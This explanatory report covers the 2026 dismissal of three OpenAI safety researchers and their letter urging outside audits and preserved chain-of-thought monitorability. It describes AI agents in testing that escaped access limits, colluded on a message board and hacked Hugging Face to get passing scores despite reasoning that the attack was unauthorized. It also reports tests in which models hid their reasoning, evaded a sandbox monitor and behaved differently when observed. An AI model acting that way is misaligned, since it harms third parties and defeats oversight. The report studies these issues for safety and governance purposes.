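# The fired OpenAI researchers' call for independent safety audits of OpenAI

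## What happened at OpenAI before the letter, and who was involved?

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the week of 28 September 2026. On 8 October they published a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. They urged OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the organisation. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models and to let its researchers keep working openly with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out, and that it agreed with their recommendations. The three deny doing anything wrong.

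The call for auditors and the dispute over the dismissals both stem from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. Korbak was the researchers' technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

### Agents, chains of thought and audits

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself over an extended time. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent keeps working towards a goal. It repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, often without a person approving each one. Companies run agents in large numbers, which makes them hard to monitor. Much of what outsiders know about the July agents comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit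 that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. The records were so long that the investigators had to use other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis.

Chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. Developers can read it, or have a second model read it and raise an alarm. OpenAI published some passages from the July agents in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One passage, about the attack on Hugging Face, includes the words "This is arguably unauthorized" and, later, "Yet goal solution." A record of commands alone would show an agent attacking a company, but the chain of thought also shows that the agent's reasoning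 had already marked the attack as probably out of bounds. That matters in working out whether the system had misread its instructions or overridden them.

Monitorability is how far people can detect a model's behaviour and intentions from evidence of this kind. It can decline if a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or writes reasoning that no longer matches what it does. OpenAI relies on monitorability. After the July incident, it announced that it would use significantly more computing power to monitor chains of thought, so that it could step in sooner when an agent misbehaves. Korbak and colleagues say that monitorability is getting worse in the most advanced models. Before his dismissal, Korbak was studying why it had dropped in what they call "Astra-class models", OpenAI's newest generation.

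People in the field often use "test", "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the differences matter for what the three researchers are asking. A test gives a model tasks and scores the results. For example, ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July, consists of 898 computer security tasks. An evaluation is a broader judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and which safeguards it needs before release. A company can evaluate its own models, as OpenAI was doing when it ran ExploitGym.

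In a safety audit, an outside evaluator checks a company's safety claims against evidence, including evidence the public cannot see. (An outside evaluator is any organisation that tests an AI company's models or checks its safety practices and is not owned by that company. The three write "auditor" and OpenAI writes "assessor".) An audit therefore examines the company as well as the model, and the auditor needs internal records and conversations with staff, which the company is normally free to refuse. By this definition, METR's work in the summer was only partly an audit, although Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, calls it one. METR had plenty of confidential evidence, but its task was to explain how the agents had behaved, and it noted that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside the scope.

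### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a hub where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, with some of the usual safeguards off so that it could measure their full ability to attack software. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access or contact with one another, but they obtained both. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also reached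 production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI's own systems, agents were able to read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not known how much this mattered. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its side and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

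OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot". Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned with public warnings about where the technology was heading, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the hack contributed to that decision. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to widen outside evaluators' access, as Anthropic was already doing.

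### The three researchers

Korbak wrote his doctorate on aligning language models (getting them to do what people intend) with reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. He then applied those techniques at Anthropic. At OpenAI he worked on chain-of-thought monitorability and co-wrote the company's safety strategy. When METR arrived, he became its technical point of contact, a role that consisted of passing information to an outside organisation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote after his dismissal, in a post that Forlini quotes.

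Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023. There he studied misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers did not intend) and was among the first to notice models becoming aware that someone was evaluating them. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations, which look at whether a model follows human intentions, and on the science of misalignment and monitorability. He also looked after an effort to get several AI companies to commit to preventing a loss of monitorability, and that job too involved talking regularly with people outside OpenAI.

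Wang interned in policy research at OpenAI in 2019. She later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led the safety cases program. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Forlini describes her as a program manager on the safety team. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. The employees' open letter of July adopted the term, and Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI.

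Most of these details come from the researchers' own accounts of their careers, but press reports independently give Korbak's role with METR and place him and Balesni on the Hugging Face investigation. The three were committed to monitorability, which they demanded that OpenAI preserve, before they joined the company. They had already started *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from across the industry, and two of them were among its lead authors.

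### METR and Redwood Research

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had asked for the analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

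Neither organisation is a regulator. They could examine what OpenAI agreed to show them, within a scope OpenAI had set, and could not compel the company to act on their findings. When the dismissals became public, METR declined to comment on them to NPR.

### The three bodies the letter addresses

Korbak and colleagues wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council because, they said, all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The three bodies' powers differ considerably, partly because OpenAI has two layers. A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, runs the business, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, sits above it.

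The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI's internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews whether the safeguards on a dangerous capability are good enough. The group can recommend approving a release, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject these recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

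That committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two state attorneys general obtained terms affecting the committee's independence. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding, requires the corporation's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The rule also covers the actions and decisions of the committee's members. The Delaware terms, reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not also sit on the corporation's board, and the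 committee's chair must be one of them.

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that Paul Christiano was about to join him. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face affair and that the company was briefing it regularly on the new controls. The three researchers were therefore writing partly to the people overseeing an investigation that two of them had worked on.

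Very little public information is available about the Mission Advisory Council. Its name suggests an advisory role, and the letter mentions oversight responsibility only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the council can require the company to do anything.

### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face.
- 26 August: METR and Redwood Research publish their report on the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI publishes its own.
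- 1 September: The Information, a technology news outlet, publishes an article on concerns about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model.
- 12 September: Altman promises independent evaluators ongoing access comparable to that of OpenAI's own staff (the September pledge).
- 1 October: The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals.
- 8 October: Korbak, Wang and Balesni publish their letter.
- 9 October: OpenAI says publicly that the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in words that ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes.
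- 22 October: The Wall Street Journal publishes a further report on the dismissals.
- 16 November: OpenAI announces agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (the November agreements).

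## What does the letter ask for, and what is its argument?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni devote much of their four-page letter to their careers and their account of the dismissals. Near the end, they make three "parting recommendations" to OpenAI. They give their reasons throughout the letter but omit some that would justify outside audits.

### The three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI must keep the public commitments it made in September to "embed third-party safety auditors within the organization". They cite Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. They add that the company should not use their firing as a pretext to pull back from its outside partnerships. They feared that it might end its work with METR, or keep outside auditors but give them "much more limited access and scope".

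The recommendation on monitorability is that "OpenAI must preserve the monitorability of frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. The three write that the industry does not yet know how to safely develop and release a model it cannot monitor. As long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they argue, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should pursue developments that reduce it further. They cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had publicly called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They also want OpenAI to back employees who try to coordinate with other companies on the problem, as Balesni had done.

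They also ask OpenAI to keep supporting "an open and transparent culture of dialogue" between its safety researchers and outside safety groups. This would require a public statement that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and clear rules on how they may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The request for rules grew out of the summer's Hugging Face investigation, which the three say had no precedent and took place while OpenAI was still developing its internal policies.

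### What the letter leaves out

On audits, the three researchers ask OpenAI only to do what its chief executive had already promised. They do not propose a law or a regulator. They also do not ask for auditors to have a veto over releases, for the Safety and Security Committee to use its power to delay a release, or for their own jobs back. They set no date for auditors to arrive and do not discuss what auditors may publish.

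That made the recommendation easy to accept. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations. This agreement commits OpenAI to little while nobody has specified how many auditors should come, what they may see, or by when. But it does make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the demand was unreasonable.

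If OpenAI takes it literally, the recommendation on monitorability would require far more. In November the company published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which found that models become better at reasoning without writing anything down as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as a model's basic training improves. Improving that training is a large part of a frontier AI company's work, and it would itself count as a development that reduces monitorability. On this reading, the three were asking for something close to a halt until companies find another way to keep their models safe.

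The researchers probably meant to rule out only certain designs, which is a much smaller demand than ruling out better models. They quote Pachocki's wish to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures" and mention their own work on getting companies to agree to limits on such architectures. It is unclear which of the two demands OpenAI's research leader was agreeing to.

### The argument for audits

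The three never set out their case for auditors step by step. Put in order, with the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Safety staff at an AI company see its risks before anyone else does. (Stated in the letter.)
2. They need close collaboration with outside experts to work out how to address those risks. (Stated.)
3. The most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, and the industry does not know how to develop safely a model that it cannot monitor. (Stated.)
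4. Fear and unclear rules can stop staff from speaking about the risks they see. (Stated.)
5. Commercial interest can lead a company to play down those risks, or to silence the staff who raise them. (The reader must supply this.)
6. Outside evaluators with standing access can find out about the risks and are freer than staff to report them. (The reader must supply this.)
7. OpenAI should therefore give outside evaluators standing access. (Stated, as a recommendation.)

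### What insiders see, and whether they can say it

Korbak's work on the drop in monitorability is a good example of staff seeing a risk early. An outsider who didn't know how OpenAI had trained its newest models would have struggled to explain the drop.

The Hugging Face incident fits the claim less well. A team at OpenAI saw the first warning sign, but the leaders who needed to know did not learn how much it mattered, and the victim was the first to see the harm. This still helps the case for audits, because an auditor would have little to add if staff always saw the risks and managers always understood them. The events of the summer suggest that leaders can miss the importance of a warning even when nobody is trying to hide it.

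The need for outside expertise is easier to dispute. OpenAI got the three researchers' expertise by hiring them from elsewhere in the field, and a rich company can hire many of its potential auditors too. So even if OpenAI lacks knowledge, it doesn't follow that the experts have to stay outside the company.

Korbak and colleagues give a better reason for independent audits when they describe the Hugging Face investigation. They count it among their "proudest achievements" and say that it helped alert the world to the state of advanced AI. OpenAI's staff could analyse the same records, and they published their own report. But the public had more reason to believe an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, whose independence from OpenAI mattered at least as much as their skill.

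The evidence about fear comes mainly from the three fired researchers. They write that communications about their firing, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. In a post quoted by NPR, Jasmine Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The research leader disputed this, writing in the memo that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Neither statement comes from the rank-and-file staff who are said to be afraid.

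The claim about fear can be true whichever side is right about the dismissals. Employees who believe, even wrongly, that their colleagues lost their jobs for talking to METR will talk to METR less. But clearer rules are the obvious way to fix confusion about the rules, and the three ask for those separately. Fear is a reason to bring in auditors only if some staff would keep quiet even under clear rules, for example because they thought management did not want to hear bad news.

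### Commercial interest and the October interview

In the letter, the three do not accuse OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety. They call the company special, say that its mission has been central to their lives and say they are proud to have been on the team. They come closest to mentioning commercial pressure when they quote Pachocki about a "race". Yet without some such commercial motive, it is hard to see why OpenAI would need outsiders to check its claims rather than just advise it.

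Two weeks later, Korbak and Balesni gave their first interview since the dismissals to the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton for NPR's *All Things Considered*, which broadcast it on 23 October. They said that OpenAI had fired them for prioritising safety over the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). Balesni had already called the firing "pretextual" on X on the day of the letter, but in the interview he and Korbak also alleged a motive.

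The researchers had also become more pessimistic about audits. Their letter described the summer's work with outside auditors as a success that OpenAI might abandon. By 23 October they were saying, in the words of NPR's headline, that independent safety audits "aren't going well". NPR's one-sentence summary does not make clear whether they meant audits at OpenAI or across the industry, or what they thought was going wrong. If they meant OpenAI, they were judging an early stage. Altman's pledge was six weeks old, the November agreements had not yet been made, and both men had been out of the company for about three weeks.

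Roose and Newton also invited two recently fired OpenAI safety researchers onto the second episode of *Machine Gods*, their new podcast with NPR. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) describes the episode as a chance for the researchers to tell their side and explain what worries them now that they have left.

The case for audits does not depend on Korbak and Balesni being right about OpenAI's motives. Their accusation is weak evidence of those motives, because OpenAI dismissed them, they have an interest in the claim, and the company denies it. But any company has some reason to describe its product as safe, just as it has some reason to describe its finances as healthy, and investors want an outside auditor to check the accounts even of firms they have no reason to suspect. If the accusation were confirmed, the case for audits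 would be much more urgent, because it would mean that safety staff had already lost their jobs to commercial pressure.

### Audits, or only collaboration?

Korbak and colleagues mostly describe collaboration, in which outsiders help a company solve a problem. An auditor instead checks whether what the company says is true, and may have to report that it is not. They write that safety staff rely on "close collaboration with outside experts" and need to work with third parties in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways". The letter's subtitle, "A note on third-party collaborations, open debate, and clear operating procedures", does not mention audits. The word "accountability" appears once, in a warning that fear and unclear rules weaken the accountability that third parties provide.

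The letter's stated reasons therefore support collaboration more than audits. If staff can see the risks but need expert help with them, OpenAI could run joint research projects or invite visiting researchers without letting any outsider check its safety claims. The case for audits depends on two assumptions the letter leaves out, that the company has a motive to play down risks and that outsiders with standing access are better placed to report them. The first is reasonable, but the second is less certain because evaluators who need OpenAI's permission to come in also risk losing access if they displease it.

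In practice, collaboration and audit are harder to separate. Investigators facing records as long as those of the July agents need insiders to explain what the records are and where to look. METR had Korbak as its contact. An auditor with formal access to everything could still easily miss a problem that a researcher would have quickly pointed out in a frank conversation. The request for open dialogue is therefore partly a way to make audits useful.

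Close contact may also make auditors reluctant to embarrass the staff whose goodwill they rely on, and employees who talk freely to an auditor may reveal something the company considers secret. OpenAI's complaint about the three is partly about such disclosures.

### Are audits more necessary or less informative when models are harder to monitor?

People other than the three have also found good evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tracked the properties that monitoring depends on during the institute's pre-release testing of models. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

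A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes several of the tests. The researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. A recent OpenAI model solved much harder problems this way than earlier models had. The researchers also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over very long stretches of text.

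In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, recent models escaped unnoticed much more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

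These results are limited because the models left things out of their reasoning on the researchers' instructions, and the institute gives no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The dismissed researchers and the company agree on at least this point. Three weeks earlier, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion. They used two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better basic training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder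 to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Pachocki co-wrote the study, as did Korbak, who contributed while he was at OpenAI.

Part of the change seems to be recent. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored, and their control got worse the longer they reasoned.

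A model that is harder to monitor is not necessarily more dangerous. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) used OpenAI's Astra to argue that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A well-behaved model does no harm even if nobody can read its reasoning, but people may be unable to tell it from a badly behaved one. People also have evidence besides the chain of thought. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by everything that helps people tell what a system is doing, including its actions and outputs, so monitorability as a whole may be falling more slowly than the OpenAI study alone would suggest.

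The decline strengthens the case for outside audits, because a company that can no longer observe its models well has less evidence for its assurances about them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI calls oversight "ever more critical", because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

But auditors use much of the same evidence as the company. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts pre-release audits as one part of oversight, along with monitoring during use and investigating incidents. In May the institute published a longer report on how all three could become harder, *Loss of Oversight* (2026) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which draws on 25 interviews with experts.

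If the July agents had reasoned silently, METR could still have counted the attackers and listed their commands, but it would have had much less evidence of why they attacked. Auditors' tests may also show mainly how a model behaves when it is being monitored. UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, 凤凰网科技 reports.

An audit of the company holds up better than an audit of the model. However opaque a model's reasoning becomes, OpenAI still has records of how it trained the model, and training has a large effect on monitorability. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the position paper that the three helped to start, Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors describe several ways in which a developer can damage it, some of them accidental:

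- If a developer rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the reasoning may become a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions.
- Rewarding only the final answer can have a similar effect, because the same parts of the model often produce both the answer and the reasoning. Pressure to make the answer look good can spread to the reasoning.
- Engineers may read chains of thought to find flaws in training tasks that let a model score well by cheating. If they fix those flaws and train again, over many rounds they may favour models whose reasoning does not reveal the cheating.

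Someone who tests the finished model sees at most the result of all this. An auditor with employee-like access could look up what OpenAI had rewarded and ask the engineers why.

Public disclosure might achieve some of the same things more easily. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, including that the monitor catches harm, and proposes an indicator for each. Each condition depends on the ones before it, so when several indicators show trouble, the earliest of them shows where monitoring first failed. If OpenAI published these indicators, outsiders could follow the decline in monitorability without internal access. But OpenAI would produce the figures itself, so anyone who doubted its other safety claims would have the same reason to doubt these. Disclosure would therefore work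 best with an auditor who could check the figures against internal records.

As monitorability declines, auditors learn less from testing models and have more need to inspect the companies that build them. This is a stronger argument for placing auditors inside OpenAI than any the three researchers make. On this argument, auditors need more time with the finished model less than they need records and conversations with staff, which are hard to get from outside.

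However, auditors could not make up for the loss of monitorability. They could establish that nobody at OpenAI can tell what a model is doing, but they might not be able to tell either. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that companies should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for capability. If OpenAI kept its promise on auditors but ignored the recommendation on monitorability, the auditors could still examine how it trained and supervised its models, but would have less and less evidence of what the models were doing.

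## What does OpenAI say the researchers did, and what do they answer?

OpenAI has said publicly that Korbak, Wang and Balesni mishandled sensitive information. It has not said what the information was, or whether anyone outside the company received it. Newspapers cite unnamed people for the more serious allegation that the three passed confidential information to an outside safety group. Only the researchers have described what OpenAI told them in person, and by their accounts it did not give all three the same reason.

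### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI first commented on 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. A spokesperson told the paper that the company had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company also said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company added that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

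An employee can break a company's procedures without leaking anything, for example by discussing a permitted subject on an unapproved app or opening a file meant for somebody else. The word "accessing" would cover a person who only looked at something. That fits what Wang says about her case better than what the other two say about theirs.

On 7 October an unnamed research leader sent staff the memo that OpenAI later gave to NPR. OpenAI said the three had not yet posted anything on social media. But the leader already agreed with the letter's recommendations, so the company had evidently received the letter privately by then. The letter also mentions "every person on this email thread". The memo's best-known line, that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, is about the company's motive, and in the passages that NPR quotes, the leader does not describe what the three did.

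OpenAI posted its fullest public statement on X on 9 October, the day after the letter came out. It said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026) and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News). The post did not describe the conduct or the information. Its main addition was the word "clear". OpenAI had called its procedures "established" a week earlier, and the three had since complained publicly that the rules were unclear.

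OpenAI also told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

These two answers are compatible. OpenAI did not deny to Fortune that METR had something to do with the dismissals, and if the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an evaluation group, some of it probably took place within that work. On this reading, OpenAI objected both to some of what the researchers did with the evaluators and to something else. But the reading depends on NPR's paraphrase of a single sentence. It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant that each of the three broke the rules repeatedly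 or that they committed several violations between them.

OpenAI has some good reasons to say little publicly. Describing a secret would reveal it, and employers rarely discuss the details of a dismissal. Neither reason would stop it from telling the three privately what they had done wrong. Balesni publicly invited the company to send them any specific concerns, and said he expected it would not.

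### What the unnamed sources added on 1 October

The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the three researchers had given confidential information to a third-party AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Other outlets repeated the claim within hours, but they relied on the same story, so their reports add no evidence.

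Nobody named the organisation. METR and Redwood Research, which had both sent people into OpenAI that summer, are obvious candidates, but this is a guess.

The first version of the Journal's story did not name the researchers either. According to Bot Mutiny, the Journal added their names later, citing anonymous sources. Korbak and colleagues write that they did not tell the media about their dismissals and would have preferred to avoid publicity. If that is true, someone else made their names public, alongside an accusation of leaking, a week before they gave their own account.

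### Korbak and METR

The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) mixes what the researchers believe about OpenAI's motives with what OpenAI told them. None of the three says the company gave safety warnings as its reason for firing them.

Korbak says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says the only reason OpenAI gave was the way he had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company gave this reason only orally and did not tell him what he had said or done wrong, or when.

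He said publicly that talking to METR was his job. That doesn't fully answer the company's objection, which by his own account was to how he did it. An employee who has permission to brief an outside organisation can still send it the wrong document, or send the right one through the wrong channel.

The letter comes closer to answering that charge. Korbak and colleagues recall that OpenAI was still developing its policies, and write that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators. They say Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood". They are claiming that he acted in good faith, but they don't say that he never broke a rule.

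METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it and could probably clear up part of this, but it declined to comment to NPR. In November it signed an agreement with OpenAI to carry out further evaluations. So OpenAI was still willing to work with METR, whatever OpenAI disliked about Korbak's communications with it.

### Balesni and the outside groups

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and wrote on X that he had never shared any.

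Balesni's denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation. Intellectual property usually means things like designs, code and trade secrets. OpenAI's phrase, "sensitive information", could also include plans, internal disagreements or unpublished test results. Balesni and OpenAI could therefore both be right, if he shared something the company regarded as sensitive that wasn't intellectual property.

The letter confirms that he shared some material. Korbak and colleagues write that he "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". They say he coordinated his cross-company work on monitorability with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and checked in with his managers throughout.

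The disagreement may therefore be over who decided what counted as sensitive. If Balesni removed the details himself and his managers knew, the company had in effect left the decision to him. But if the rules required a formal review that he skipped, even careful editing would not have met them. It also matters what his superiors approved, since an executive may support an agreement between companies without approving every document an employee sends out to get one.

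Balesni says that board members and executives knew about his work. This makes his account easier to check than Korbak's in one respect, because they could confirm or deny that they knew without disclosing anything secret. None of them appears to have done so publicly.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Her explanation, set out in the letter, has nothing to do with outside evaluators:

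1. The executive gave her access to the inbox for recruiting work.
2. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, and the department failed to do so. She could not remove the access or log out herself.
3. Her email program showed both inboxes together, without indicating which one a message was meant for.
4. She accidentally opened a sensitive email.
5. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

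Most of these steps would have left records. The IT department should have Wang's requests, the email system may have logged which messages she opened, and the executive should remember whether she reported the mistake. OpenAI has not published any of these records or publicly disputed her account. If her account is complete, she made one mistake and reported it at once, which seems like an odd reason to fire someone. But OpenAI says there were repeated violations. If that applies to her individually, either her account leaves something out or the company did not tell her everything.

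She seems to suspect the latter. She posted that the reasons OpenAI gave were "simply not adding up" and that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

Her account is also hard to reconcile with the claim by the Journal's sources that all three gave confidential information to a safety organisation. Opening an email by mistake is different from sharing it, and nobody has publicly said that she passed its contents on. Either OpenAI suspected her of something more than it told her, or the sources were describing three different cases as if they were one.

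### The leak to The Information

On 1 September The Information published its article on Astra, a model whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. The investigation of the three began when OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Journal's later reporting.

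Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say they do not know who was. They also argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their talks with other companies about limits on unmonitorable designs.

The argument about motive is plausible but not decisive. Companies may be less willing to discuss their designs with one another after a rival's designs have appeared in the press, so someone running such talks would have had reason to keep quiet. But someone who had lost faith in the talks might have seen publicity as the only option left. The denial itself is stronger evidence, because it is specific and a single message to a reporter could disprove it.

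OpenAI does not accuse the three of leaking to The Information in any of its reported statements. If the company had found its leaker, it would have had an obvious reason to say so. It may have been investigating the leak and dismissed the three for other offences it found along the way. That happens in many investigations and does not necessarily make the later findings wrong, but it would help explain why press reports describe a leak while OpenAI describes mishandling.

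The letter mentions another rumour, about "a shared board-level memo". The three write that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them and that they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. They do not say what the assumption is, and it is unclear who was supposed to have shared the memo or with whom.

### Phones and disappearing messages

The Wall Street Journal published a much more detailed account on 22 October. OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats, as Free Press Journal recounts. Signal is a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which is presumably why OpenAI needed the phones.

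The security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to EconoTimes. This setting deletes messages after a chosen time. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing Greenblatt details of its internal model designs.

Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the July agents, so some private conversation between him and Korbak or Balesni would have been natural, and during the investigation it may have been necessary. But OpenAI had set the scope of that investigation, and permission to discuss how the July agents behaved would not automatically extend to the design of Astra. Neither EconoTimes nor Free Press Journal gives the dates of the messages, so it is hard to tell which subject they were likely about.

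The two subjects were also closely related in Korbak's and Balesni's work on monitorability. It must be difficult to discuss such work with an outside expert without saying something about how a model works. An employee could commit a violation without intending to, and a suspicious employer could see one in a fairly ordinary technical exchange.

The disappearing messages make it harder to find out what happened, because once they are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything. Anyone hiding a leak would want to use them, but so would people who like privacy, and some turn the setting on for all their chats. The security staff could establish that the setting was on and could read whatever remained. The word "suspected" matters in the account of the model designs, since no published report says that OpenAI found a message containing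 them.

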